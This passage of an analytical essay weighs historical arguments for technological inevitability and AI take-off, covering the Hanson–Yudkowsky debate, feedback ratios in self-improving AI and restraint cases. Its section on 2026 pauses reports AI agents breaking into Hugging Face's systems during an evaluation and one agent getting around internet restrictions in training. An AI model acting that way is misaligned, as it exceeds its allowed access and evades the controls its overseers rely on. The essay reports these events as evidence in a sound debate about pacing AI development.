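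Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their method can't establish this, because a citation database contains only papers that were written. Papers that displace the same predecessor also aren't always independent. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick described in one paper and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling in another, in the same issue of *Nature*. Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

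A finding in *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy's review of the research, matters more for AI. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for other ideas. Many companies expect advanced AI to be enormously valuable, so if one of them had failed to find a useful method, another would probably have found it.

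This supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that no single inventor is indispensable, but their argument requires more. Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and no government was trying to stop them. We can infer that Americans would have had telephones without Bell, but not what would have happened if the countries able to build telephones had agreed not to.

### How many independent civilisations are there?

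Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 and met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Spanish and the Aztecs had in common, including irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton, currency, hereditary nobles and tax officials. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that certain technologies and social structures must emerge at given stages.

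The similarities are striking, but the list leaves out differences that mattered greatly to both sides. The Spanish had steel swords, guns, ocean-going ships and an alphabet, and the Aztecs had none of these. Spain had also borrowed some of the items on the list. Its zero came from India by way of Arab mathematicians, so the parallel is between India and Mexico rather than Spain and Mexico.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, discusses the wheel in *Technocalvinism*, whose title refers to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. He points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built long paved roads. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

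Perhaps wheels were not worth the trouble for the Aztecs, who lived among mountains and forests without horses or oxen. If so, societies might still adopt whatever works best, but what works best would depend on local conditions. Predicting what people will do with AI would then require knowing the equivalent conditions for AI, which we can't learn from the Aztecs.

There are also few civilisations to compare. Scholars usually credit three or four places with inventing writing independently: Mesopotamia, China, Mesoamerica and possibly Egypt. Barnett and colleagues give all four as examples, so their sample is nearly complete, but it includes only places where people invented writing. The Incas governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords instead. Most peoples elsewhere in the Old World borrowed writing from their neighbours, so by Galton's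 reasoning they don't count as further cases.

Farming is a better example for Barnett and colleagues. People began to cultivate plants independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. Even these cases may share a cause, because the climate became warmer and more stable after the last ice age. But so many peoples are unlikely to have taken up farming by coincidence, which suggests that a very useful technology will often appear more than once when conditions allow.

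A problem may have more than one efficient solution. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. He cites these clusters as evidence that inventions arrive in an orderly way, but they also show that people who solve a problem often have several methods to choose from.

### Competition as a selection mechanism

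In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a reason for societies to converge, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their technologies and the institutions that go with them, and some combinations bring more wealth or military power. Societies with these combinations conquer or outgrow their rivals, some of which survive by copying them. Eventually, most societies use technologies that help them compete, whether or not anybody likes the result.

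Farming may have spread this way. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers. But farming supports far more people per square kilometre, and farmers took over most of the land worth cultivating.

The mechanism works only if the advantage is large and comes soon enough to affect the competition. Rivals must also be able to copy the technology, or be weak enough for its owners to displace them. Finally, the competitors must be unable to reach an agreement that keeps everyone from using it. From the early seventeenth century, Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and its rulers let their firearms fall far behind Europe's. When American warships arrived in 1853, competition returned, and Japan rearmed within a few decades.

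Dafoe argued that the scale of analysis matters too. Someone who studies the design of one machine will find people making choices, while someone who compares many societies over centuries will mostly see the results of competition. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes the electric motor in household refrigerators to the influence of the electric power industry, since gas refrigerators were also possible. The choice between gas and electricity was real, but households in rich countries would probably have had refrigerators either way.

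Much of the dispute over full automation is about which of these it resembles. Barnett and colleagues compare it to refrigeration, which would have arrived in one form or another. Drago thinks it is more like the electric motor. He argues that AI that assists people, together with powerful narrow systems, might bring similar benefits without replacing human workers.

Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good reason to expect autonomous machines to replace those that need an operator wherever they are cheap and reliable enough. The claim that they will become cheap and reliable enough for virtually every job rests on the premise that a machine can "in principle" perform any task. Leontief used nearly the same words in 1983. Predicting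 that machines will do these jobs, and not only that they can, also requires evidence about costs.

Drago expects assistive AI to improve quickly because it has more potential customers, and he compares it to solar power, which became cheaper as more people bought it. He admits he can't guarantee this. He also has a commercial interest, because his company is developing AI models for individual users.

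### The record of restraint

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed restraint. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. However, someone arguing that restraint works could list successes just as easily, and either list would consist of cases chosen for their outcome.

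Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argued in his 2022 essay *Paths Untaken* that restraint is more common than people assume. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts examined three cases in more detail: geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In a 2023 summary, his colleague Rick Korzekwa estimated the value at stake to be hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. He thought social norms could strongly discourage a technology, especially when backed by enforceable rules.

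Korzekwa also noted that it was unclear who could have captured this value. Challenge trials might have shown sooner which Covid-19 vaccines worked, and everyone would have benefited, but no country would have gained a lasting lead over its rivals. This case is therefore evidence against the broad claim that people always take up a valuable technology, but only weak evidence against the narrower claim that people can't resist one that their competitors would use against them.

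Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the narrower claim because they have no substitute. Barnett and colleagues cite them as a failure of restraint, since many countries built and stockpiled them. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) mentions that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them too. None of the three has them today, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although many more could make them. Several of the countries without them rely on American protection, so they have not fully given up the advantage. Still, the example supports the claim that some country will build a technology much better than the claim that every country able to build it will.

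Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is reasonable. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, so no country has yet fallen behind by not cloning people.

But this answer narrows the claim. Early in the essay, Barnett and colleagues write that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are in place. When they later discuss cloning, they defend this only for technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objected that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people have refused a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say its advantage must have been too small.

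Researchers could test the narrower claim by rating each technology's advantages before looking at what became of it. They could record how much a user stood to gain, how soon, and who would lose as a result, then check whether restraint failed more often for the technologies rated higher. Barnett and colleagues don't attempt this, so their cases illustrate the claim but don't test it.

Barnett and colleagues explain the restrictions on nuclear power by the availability of substitutes such as coal and gas. Drago replies that people can create substitutes. For decades solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels, and governments subsidised them until they could. He thinks this shows that people can steer technology by developing the safer option first. It is good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies become practical, which Barnett and colleagues deny.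 But the people who paid for solar panels still wanted electricity, so the case doesn't show that anyone can make a society give up a large benefit altogether.

Other critics have stressed how much can depend on one person. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. This shows that two countries with the same technologies can end up in very different situations, though not that anyone could have prevented the invention of missiles. The same critics point out that Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, with much smaller effects, partly because Chinese has thousands of characters. So the consequences of an invention could vary even if the invention itself were inevitable.

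### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

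On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to do the same.

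OpenAI soon paused again. On 20 September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. The company then said it would stop all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools, and most other tool use by those models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

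Meanwhile, the competition continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026), though the two governments did agree to set up a channel on AI safety. An agreement that removed the pressure to compete would have to go much further and include companies and countries that had not paused.

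These pauses show that a company can give up some speed in a race it considers important. They don't contradict Barnett and colleagues, who allow for delay. A short pause is also weak evidence of how long restraints last. Suppose that restraints on a technology like AI last five years on average, as someone might guess from the American encryption rules, and have the same chance of breaking down at any moment. A restraint then has a 99.2 per cent chance of surviving its first two weeks. If restraints instead last a century on average, the chance is 99.96 per cent. These chances are almost equal, so a two-week pause barely favours either assumption. The chance of surviving twenty years would be about 2 per cent under the first assumption and 82 per cent under the second, so a pause that long would favour the second by about 45 to 1.

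Even twenty years without full automation would not refute a claim that it will happen eventually. Borretti proposes attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable", because almost anything may happen over the whole future of humanity. He thinks superintelligent AI is not inevitable within ten years, since only a few companies can advance the technology, and doing so takes hundreds of billions of dollars. He counts two such companies, leaving out Google and the Chinese developers, but even with them included there would be few enough for governments to regulate.

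Borretti also objects to the step from "it will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now", which he compares to choosing to die today because everyone dies someday. Barnett and colleagues argue separately for hurrying, because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth, so that any delay would lead to more deaths. But earlier the same year, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett had put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. If he is right, a delay of a few decades could decide whether most people working today ever have to live on something other than their wages.

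## How do AI take-off scenarios argue from history?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect machines to take over almost every job, including designing better machines. Many forecasters think that job matters more than all the others, because each machine could then help build its successor. An AI take-off is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A slow take-off would last years or decades, and a fast one months, weeks or even hours.

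### Good's argument and Vinge's confidence

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, gave the classic argument for a fast take-off. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
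2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

None of these steps refers to the past. Good also predicted that someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument is about what would happen after someone builds one, so it doesn't depend on the date.

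The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A machine might design a slightly better one, but the next improvement might be harder to make. The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, whereas many thousands of people design computers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher standard, defining an intelligence explosion as a fairly rapid chain of events that leads to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

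Vernor Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*). He said that how this would happen was "not important" (quoted in Fisher and Severini).

Ten years later he gave a reason for this confidence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, lists four ways people might create superhuman intelligence: a computer might become intelligent, a large network might, people might connect themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. If one fails, another might work.

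The list of routes strengthens the forecast more if the routes are independent. If each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 per cent. But Vinge says that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, they count as one route, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51 per cent.

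Vinge used evolution to argue that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to most problems only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can imagine several solutions and discard the bad ones. He thought this made us thousands of times faster at many problems. Machines that simulated solutions at much higher speeds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, he called the rise of humans within the animal kingdom "the closest analogy".

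This comparison rests on a real similarity, since in both cases a faster way of testing ideas replaces a slower one. The human case shows that such a change can put one species far ahead of the rest, but it is a single case, and a slow one by human standards. Our species is about 300,000 years old and took up farming only in the last 12,000, so its history gives no basis for a timetable of weeks or months. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to point to when he tried to describe what would happen soon after the Singularity.

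Vinge was more careful than many later writers to say what would count against his forecast. If the Singularity was not coming, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The speed of single processors did level off at about that time, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, and AI developers now use chips that do many calculations at once. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

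### When does feedback become an explosion?

Whether Good's fourth step follows from his third depends on a quantity he didn't mention. Suppose that a company makes its AI 10 per cent better at research, and that the improved AI then finds a further gain 0.8 times as large as the first. If every gain leads to another in the same proportion, the total is

10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 per cent.

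If each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before, the total is 10 + 12 + 14.4 + …, which grows without limit.

| Rounds of improvement | Each gain 0.8 times the last | Each gain the same size | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 50% | 74% |
| 10 | 45% | 100% | 260% |
| 20 | 49% | 200% | 1,867% |
| In the long run | 50% | no limit | no limit |

If each gain in AI produces another 0.8 times as large, AI is improving itself and four fifths of the final gain comes from the feedback, but there is no explosion. Evidence that AI helps to build better AI is therefore not enough to support Good's conclusion, which requires each gain to produce one at least as large.

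The ratio doesn't determine how long a round takes. Twenty rounds of one week each would be over in five months. If every round required a new kind of chip that took two years to design and manufacture, twenty rounds would take forty years.

The ratio of each gain to the previous one can also change. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out. The gains are then 10, 12, 13.2, 13.2, 11.9, 9.5 and so on, and the total levels off at about 84 per cent. Someone who measured only the first two rounds would think an explosion was beginning.

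### What Hanson and Yudkowsky took from the past

Robin Hanson, whose three growth modes suggested that a fourth might follow, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about take-off in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), both think machine intelligence will more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expect its impact to be almost unprecedented. They disagreed mainly over whether a single AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

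Hanson began with tools that help improve each other. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to improve its tools in private until it could suddenly dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance.

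The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext (linked documents, as on the web) and video conferencing. He understood the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

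Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison. He accepted that human brains and the first self-copying molecules had taken over the world, but he thought they differed from Engelbart's team mainly in the strength of the feedback, meaning how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

| Past case | What Hanson took from it | What Yudkowsky took from it |
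|---|---|---|
| The first life | One form eliminated every rival, partly because little information leaked to others | Cumulative search began, and no earlier trend could have predicted it |
| Human brains | One of a few sudden jumps in growth rates | A better kind of search overtook evolution |
| Farming and industry | Two more such jumps, in which knowledge spread and the winners were less dominant | Too low a standard for judging AI |
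| Engelbart's team | Self-improving tools do not let a small group take over | The feedback was too weak |

Engelbart's failure does little to settle whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right, because his team had almost no chance of taking over the world on either view. On Yudkowsky's view, this was because the team's members could not improve their own minds. The failure does count against a cruder theory that any group with self-improving tools would pull far ahead of everyone else, but neither man held that theory.

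### Abstractions and causes

The disagreement about cases reflected a deeper one about method. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was relying on surface resemblance. He argued that every prediction ignores some details, and that it succeeds if the ones it keeps are those that matter. He took his concepts from the study of economic growth, and wrote in a comment to Yudkowsky that thousands of researchers in that field had tested them over decades. One of these concepts was information leakage. Rivals could copy farmers and factory owners far more easily than early organisms could copy one another, so he expected the gains from AI to spread too.

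Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI by one name, "singularity", nearly assumes the conclusion. He used hemlock, the poison that killed Socrates, to illustrate predicting from causes instead. We could predict that Socrates will die because other people who drank hemlock died, but we could also predict it from what the poison does to the junction between nerves and muscles, even if nobody had drunk it before.

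Elsewhere in the debate he divided forecasting problems into three kinds. When we understand every part precisely, as with a rocket to the moon, we can calculate a result nobody has yet seen. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, such as finishing an essay or a building project, we should go by how those turned out, because people planning their own projects are too optimistic. But when the causes change, he thought, there may be no suitable past cases, and the best we can do is reason about the new causes and draw only rough conclusions.

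His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He said that if minds a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, no matter how long the old trend had lasted.

He was probably right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on everything besides thinking. For work that people do in sequence,

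overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time that stays slow + share that gets faster ÷ how much faster it gets).

If engineers spend 90 per cent of their time thinking and 10 per cent waiting for factories and experiments, thinking a million times faster makes the whole job only about ten times faster. So the claim that faster minds bring faster progress can't by itself establish that a take-off would last weeks. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claimed no particular number.

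Yudkowsky also asked how well causal reasoning had done in the past when it conflicted with simple extrapolation, and said it was hard to think of a case. His method therefore had no track record on the kind of problem he was applying it to. Hanson acknowledged uncertainty too, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

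In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky mocked people who built neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and expected intelligence to emerge because brains are also networks. He called this "science by voodoo doll" and wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their developers can't fully explain how they work. The resemblance to brains was a better clue than Yudkowsky thought, although he was right that it doesn't guarantee intelligence, since many brain-like programs of the 1980s accomplished little.

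Hanson was also wrong about how machine intelligence would be built. The two had discussed programming it by hand and copying a scanned human brain, and Hanson guessed that the copied brain would come first. Companies instead trained large networks on enormous amounts of text. Neither concepts from growth economics nor a model of the causes had predicted this.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky described what he called reference class tennis. One critic had put belief in the Singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", which the critic said had a success rate of zero. Hanson put the Singularity itself in a class with human brains, farming and industry, and predicted an enormous acceleration. Both used base rates but reached nearly opposite forecasts. Hanson replied in the comments on *Conversation-Halter* that using past cases differs from modelling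 causes only in degree, and that what matters is how well grounded the concepts are. I agree with that principle, but it doesn't tell forecasters which class to use.

### How often does progress jump?

Hanson and Yudkowsky each relied on a few enormous events. AI Impacts, which later studied restraint, looked for many smaller ones. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), its founder, Katja Grace, reported on nearly forty trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships and the time a message takes to cross the Atlantic.

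The researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to cover the same distance. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are one example. The highest temperature at which one worked rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 23 in 1973, or roughly 0.3 kelvin a year. In 1987 it jumped from about 35 to 93, a rise of 58 that would have taken nearly two centuries at the earlier rate.

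Grace counted a jump as large if it equalled more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly qualified, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and this superconductor. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of one in any year, or about 3 per cent over thirty years.

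This base rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers chose many of the trends that they already suspected of containing jumps. The result also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but at first they were not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. A large jump also need not matter much. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was far bigger than any earlier ship, but it lost money for one owner after another.

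The study is useful evidence against the views that technology never jumps and that it usually does. It is less useful for judging take-off, because a hundred years of progress at the recent pace of AI would be a far bigger change than a hundred years of progress in shipbuilding. A fast take-off also doesn't require a jump. At a ratio of 1.2 and one round a week, AI would improve smoothly, but people would still have only a few months to react.

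### Putting the feedback into a scenario

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes the feedback in a fictional scenario with dates. A company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to speed up the research that leads to the next. The authors express the speed-up as a multiplier, which is three if OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in three weeks without it.

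In the scenario, the multiplier on OpenBrain's research speed is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027 and about 50 in September 2027. Progress doesn't grow in proportion to the number of researchers. By March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times human speed, but its research goes only four times faster because it runs short of computers for experiments and extra programming helps less and less. The later rise to about 50 comes from AI that is also better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

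AI take-off scenarios draw on history mainly through recent trends in what AI can do. The multipliers are the forecasters' judgements, since no past case could supply them. But past research provides some evidence about the feedback condition. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would let the same computers do twice as much research, so a value above one would make each doubling come sooner than the last. Their estimates ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, which is consistent with both a take-off that accelerates and one that fades.

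Fisher and Severini draw a more sceptical conclusion from a longer record. They cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every thirteen years. Each new idea takes more research effort than the last, which lowers the feedback ratio, so Fisher and Severini suggest that technological growth may slow down. That follows only if research effort grows too slowly to compensate. Chips kept improving for decades because companies hired many more researchers, and a company that can copy an AI researcher could double its research workforce in much less than thirteen years. Falling research productivity is a real obstacle, but the study measured it over a period when all researchers were human.

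Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the endpoint rather than on a particular path like OpenBrain's. They tell a story about an AI called Sable, but only as one way things could go. The chance of reaching an endpoint by some route is at least as high as the chance of reaching it by one particular route, but both chances could be low. Their endpoint also doesn't require a feedback ratio above one, because human researchers could keep improving AI until it surpassed them. The ratio does affect how much warning people would get, and so whether they could stop.

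### Is AI too different to compare?

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay posted on a Substack about AI policy, attacked how people defend AI take-off forecasts. When someone points out that humans have controlled other humans for millennia, defenders reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When someone points out that computing power limits AI research, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the limit. Defenders can dismiss any past case like this, because nobody has specified the future system well enough to say what it couldn't do.

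The essay argues that this premise explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. It also claims that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who debated intensely but overlooked what later mattered most for economic growth.

The complaint is fair when "it would find a way" is the whole answer. But the claim that such arguments have a poor record rests on an example chosen because it ended badly, with no count of similar arguments that succeeded. One commenter, which identified itself as an autonomous AI agent, pointed out that the objection applies in both directions, because if we don't know enough to exclude AI from a reference class, we don't know enough to include it in one either. Another reader replied that electricity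 and television didn't automate all mental work, but that nobody had a clear account of how they could. The reader argued that we do have such an account for AI, so the earlier cases are weak evidence.

In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) says that an AI that develops its own successor would belong to a class of technology that has never existed, and that it could arrive within two years. He compares it to a 3D printer that prints a more precise print head for itself with no outside technology.

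Machine tools are a partial precedent for AI that improves itself. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut accurate screws, and engineers used such screws to build better lathes. Precision improved greatly over the following century, but without runaway acceleration. The example shows that self-improving tools can bring long, steady progress. It can't show what happens when the tools also come up with the ideas, as Clark expects, because people did all the designing.

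Clark himself relies on the past when he argues that progress will continue. He says that performance has grown somewhat predictably with the computing power and data companies use, and that they have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars. This is good evidence that AI will keep improving over the next few years, but weaker evidence about AI that builds its own successor, because people still directed the work during the period the trend covers.

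Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is less about machines than about how people think history works. They say anyone taking a position has to answer three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. They think none of the answers can be proved scientifically. This describes much of the debate well, including Hanson and Yudkowsky's. But they are too pessimistic about the third question, at least over short periods. Although nobody can prove how innovation will proceed over a century, a company can measure whether its AI is speeding up its own research.

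### Measuring the speed of AI research

When the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate came out as a book, Econlib (2013) objected that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. There was very little to observe then, but AI companies now use their own products to do research, and they publish some of the results.

Clark says that when he returned to Anthropic from parental leave in February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it. There was far more code, and people spent more of their time checking it. In one experiment, a single person set the first research directions for a team of nine AI agents and left them to investigate.

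Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and it has an interest in those models looking capable.

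Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. The formula for sequential work shows how AI can take over a large share of the work while overall speed rises only modestly. Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now takes none. If everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to make half the work instantaneous. These assumptions are crude, since AI also helps with work that people lead, and somebody has to check what it produces.

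Other evidence suggests that human judgement is still one of the slow parts of research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that agents can do the experiments without reaching a conclusion that experts accept.

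Something similar happens in ordinary software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. If as much of the gain is lost in AI research, counting lines of code will greatly exaggerate the feedback.

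Researchers can also look for feedback in the capabilities of finished models. Clark uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than forty tests into one score, and sees accelerating growth. The research organisation Epoch AI found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, but the rise has been fairly steady since then. The best score went from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year, which is close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024. If AI's contribution to research had strongly accelerated progress by then, the effect should have begun to show in these scores, unless something else was slowing progress at the same time.

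This test is weak evidence either way. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness, so usefulness could have grown faster or slower than the steady rise in points suggests. Companies were also spending far more on computers each year, which would have raised the scores even without help from AI. And developers begin work on a model many months before its release, so the September score mostly reflects research that people did with earlier and weaker assistants.

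A better test would hold computing power fixed and compare successive generations of AI researchers on the same problem. If the first makes a training method 10 per cent more efficient, and the second, starting from that method, adds less than 10 per cent, the gains are shrinking. Companies could run such comparisons now and let outsiders check them. Clark expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028. A series of results would give people some warning of whether such a successor is likely to start an explosion or be just another improvement.

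## How accurate are forecasts made from historical analogies?

Hanson and Yudkowsky used the same past events to make opposite forecasts about AI take-off, and nobody can yet say which of them was right. Strikes, takeovers and border disputes end much sooner, so researchers can collect forecasts about them and count how many come true.

Green and Armstrong (2007) used eight real conflicts in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. In another, nurses raised their pay demand and threatened more strikes. They e-mailed experts a description of each conflict, no longer than two pages and disguised if people might recognise the conflict, with a list of three to six possible outcomes.

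Some experts picked an outcome from a list. Others first named as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome on the list was closest to how each case had ended. The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. Their 2004 working paper gives the detailed results.

| How the forecast was made | Number of forecasts | Correct |
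|---|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | – | 28% |
| Experts without analogies | 106 | 32% |
| Experts who listed analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – who listed only one | 53 | 38% |
| – who listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – who listed two or more and knew the closest at first hand | 23 | 60% |

Forecasts made by listing analogies were more accurate than unaided forecasts in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where 57 per cent of the forecasts made by listing analogies were right, compared with 73 per cent of the unaided forecasts.

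The 60 per cent figure is less certain. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and someone who can recall two similar takeovers may forecast better because they know more about takeovers. But general experience didn't seem to help, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

In 22 cases, an expert listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. The experts' own forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the forecasts derived from their analogies were right 45 per cent of the time. This is a better comparison because both figures come from the same people, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gap, but the sample is small.

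The conditions also favoured arguing from the past, because there have been thousands of strikes and takeovers and the experts only had to choose from a short list. No society has yet automated all work, so people forecasting full automation have no first-hand knowledge of an earlier case.

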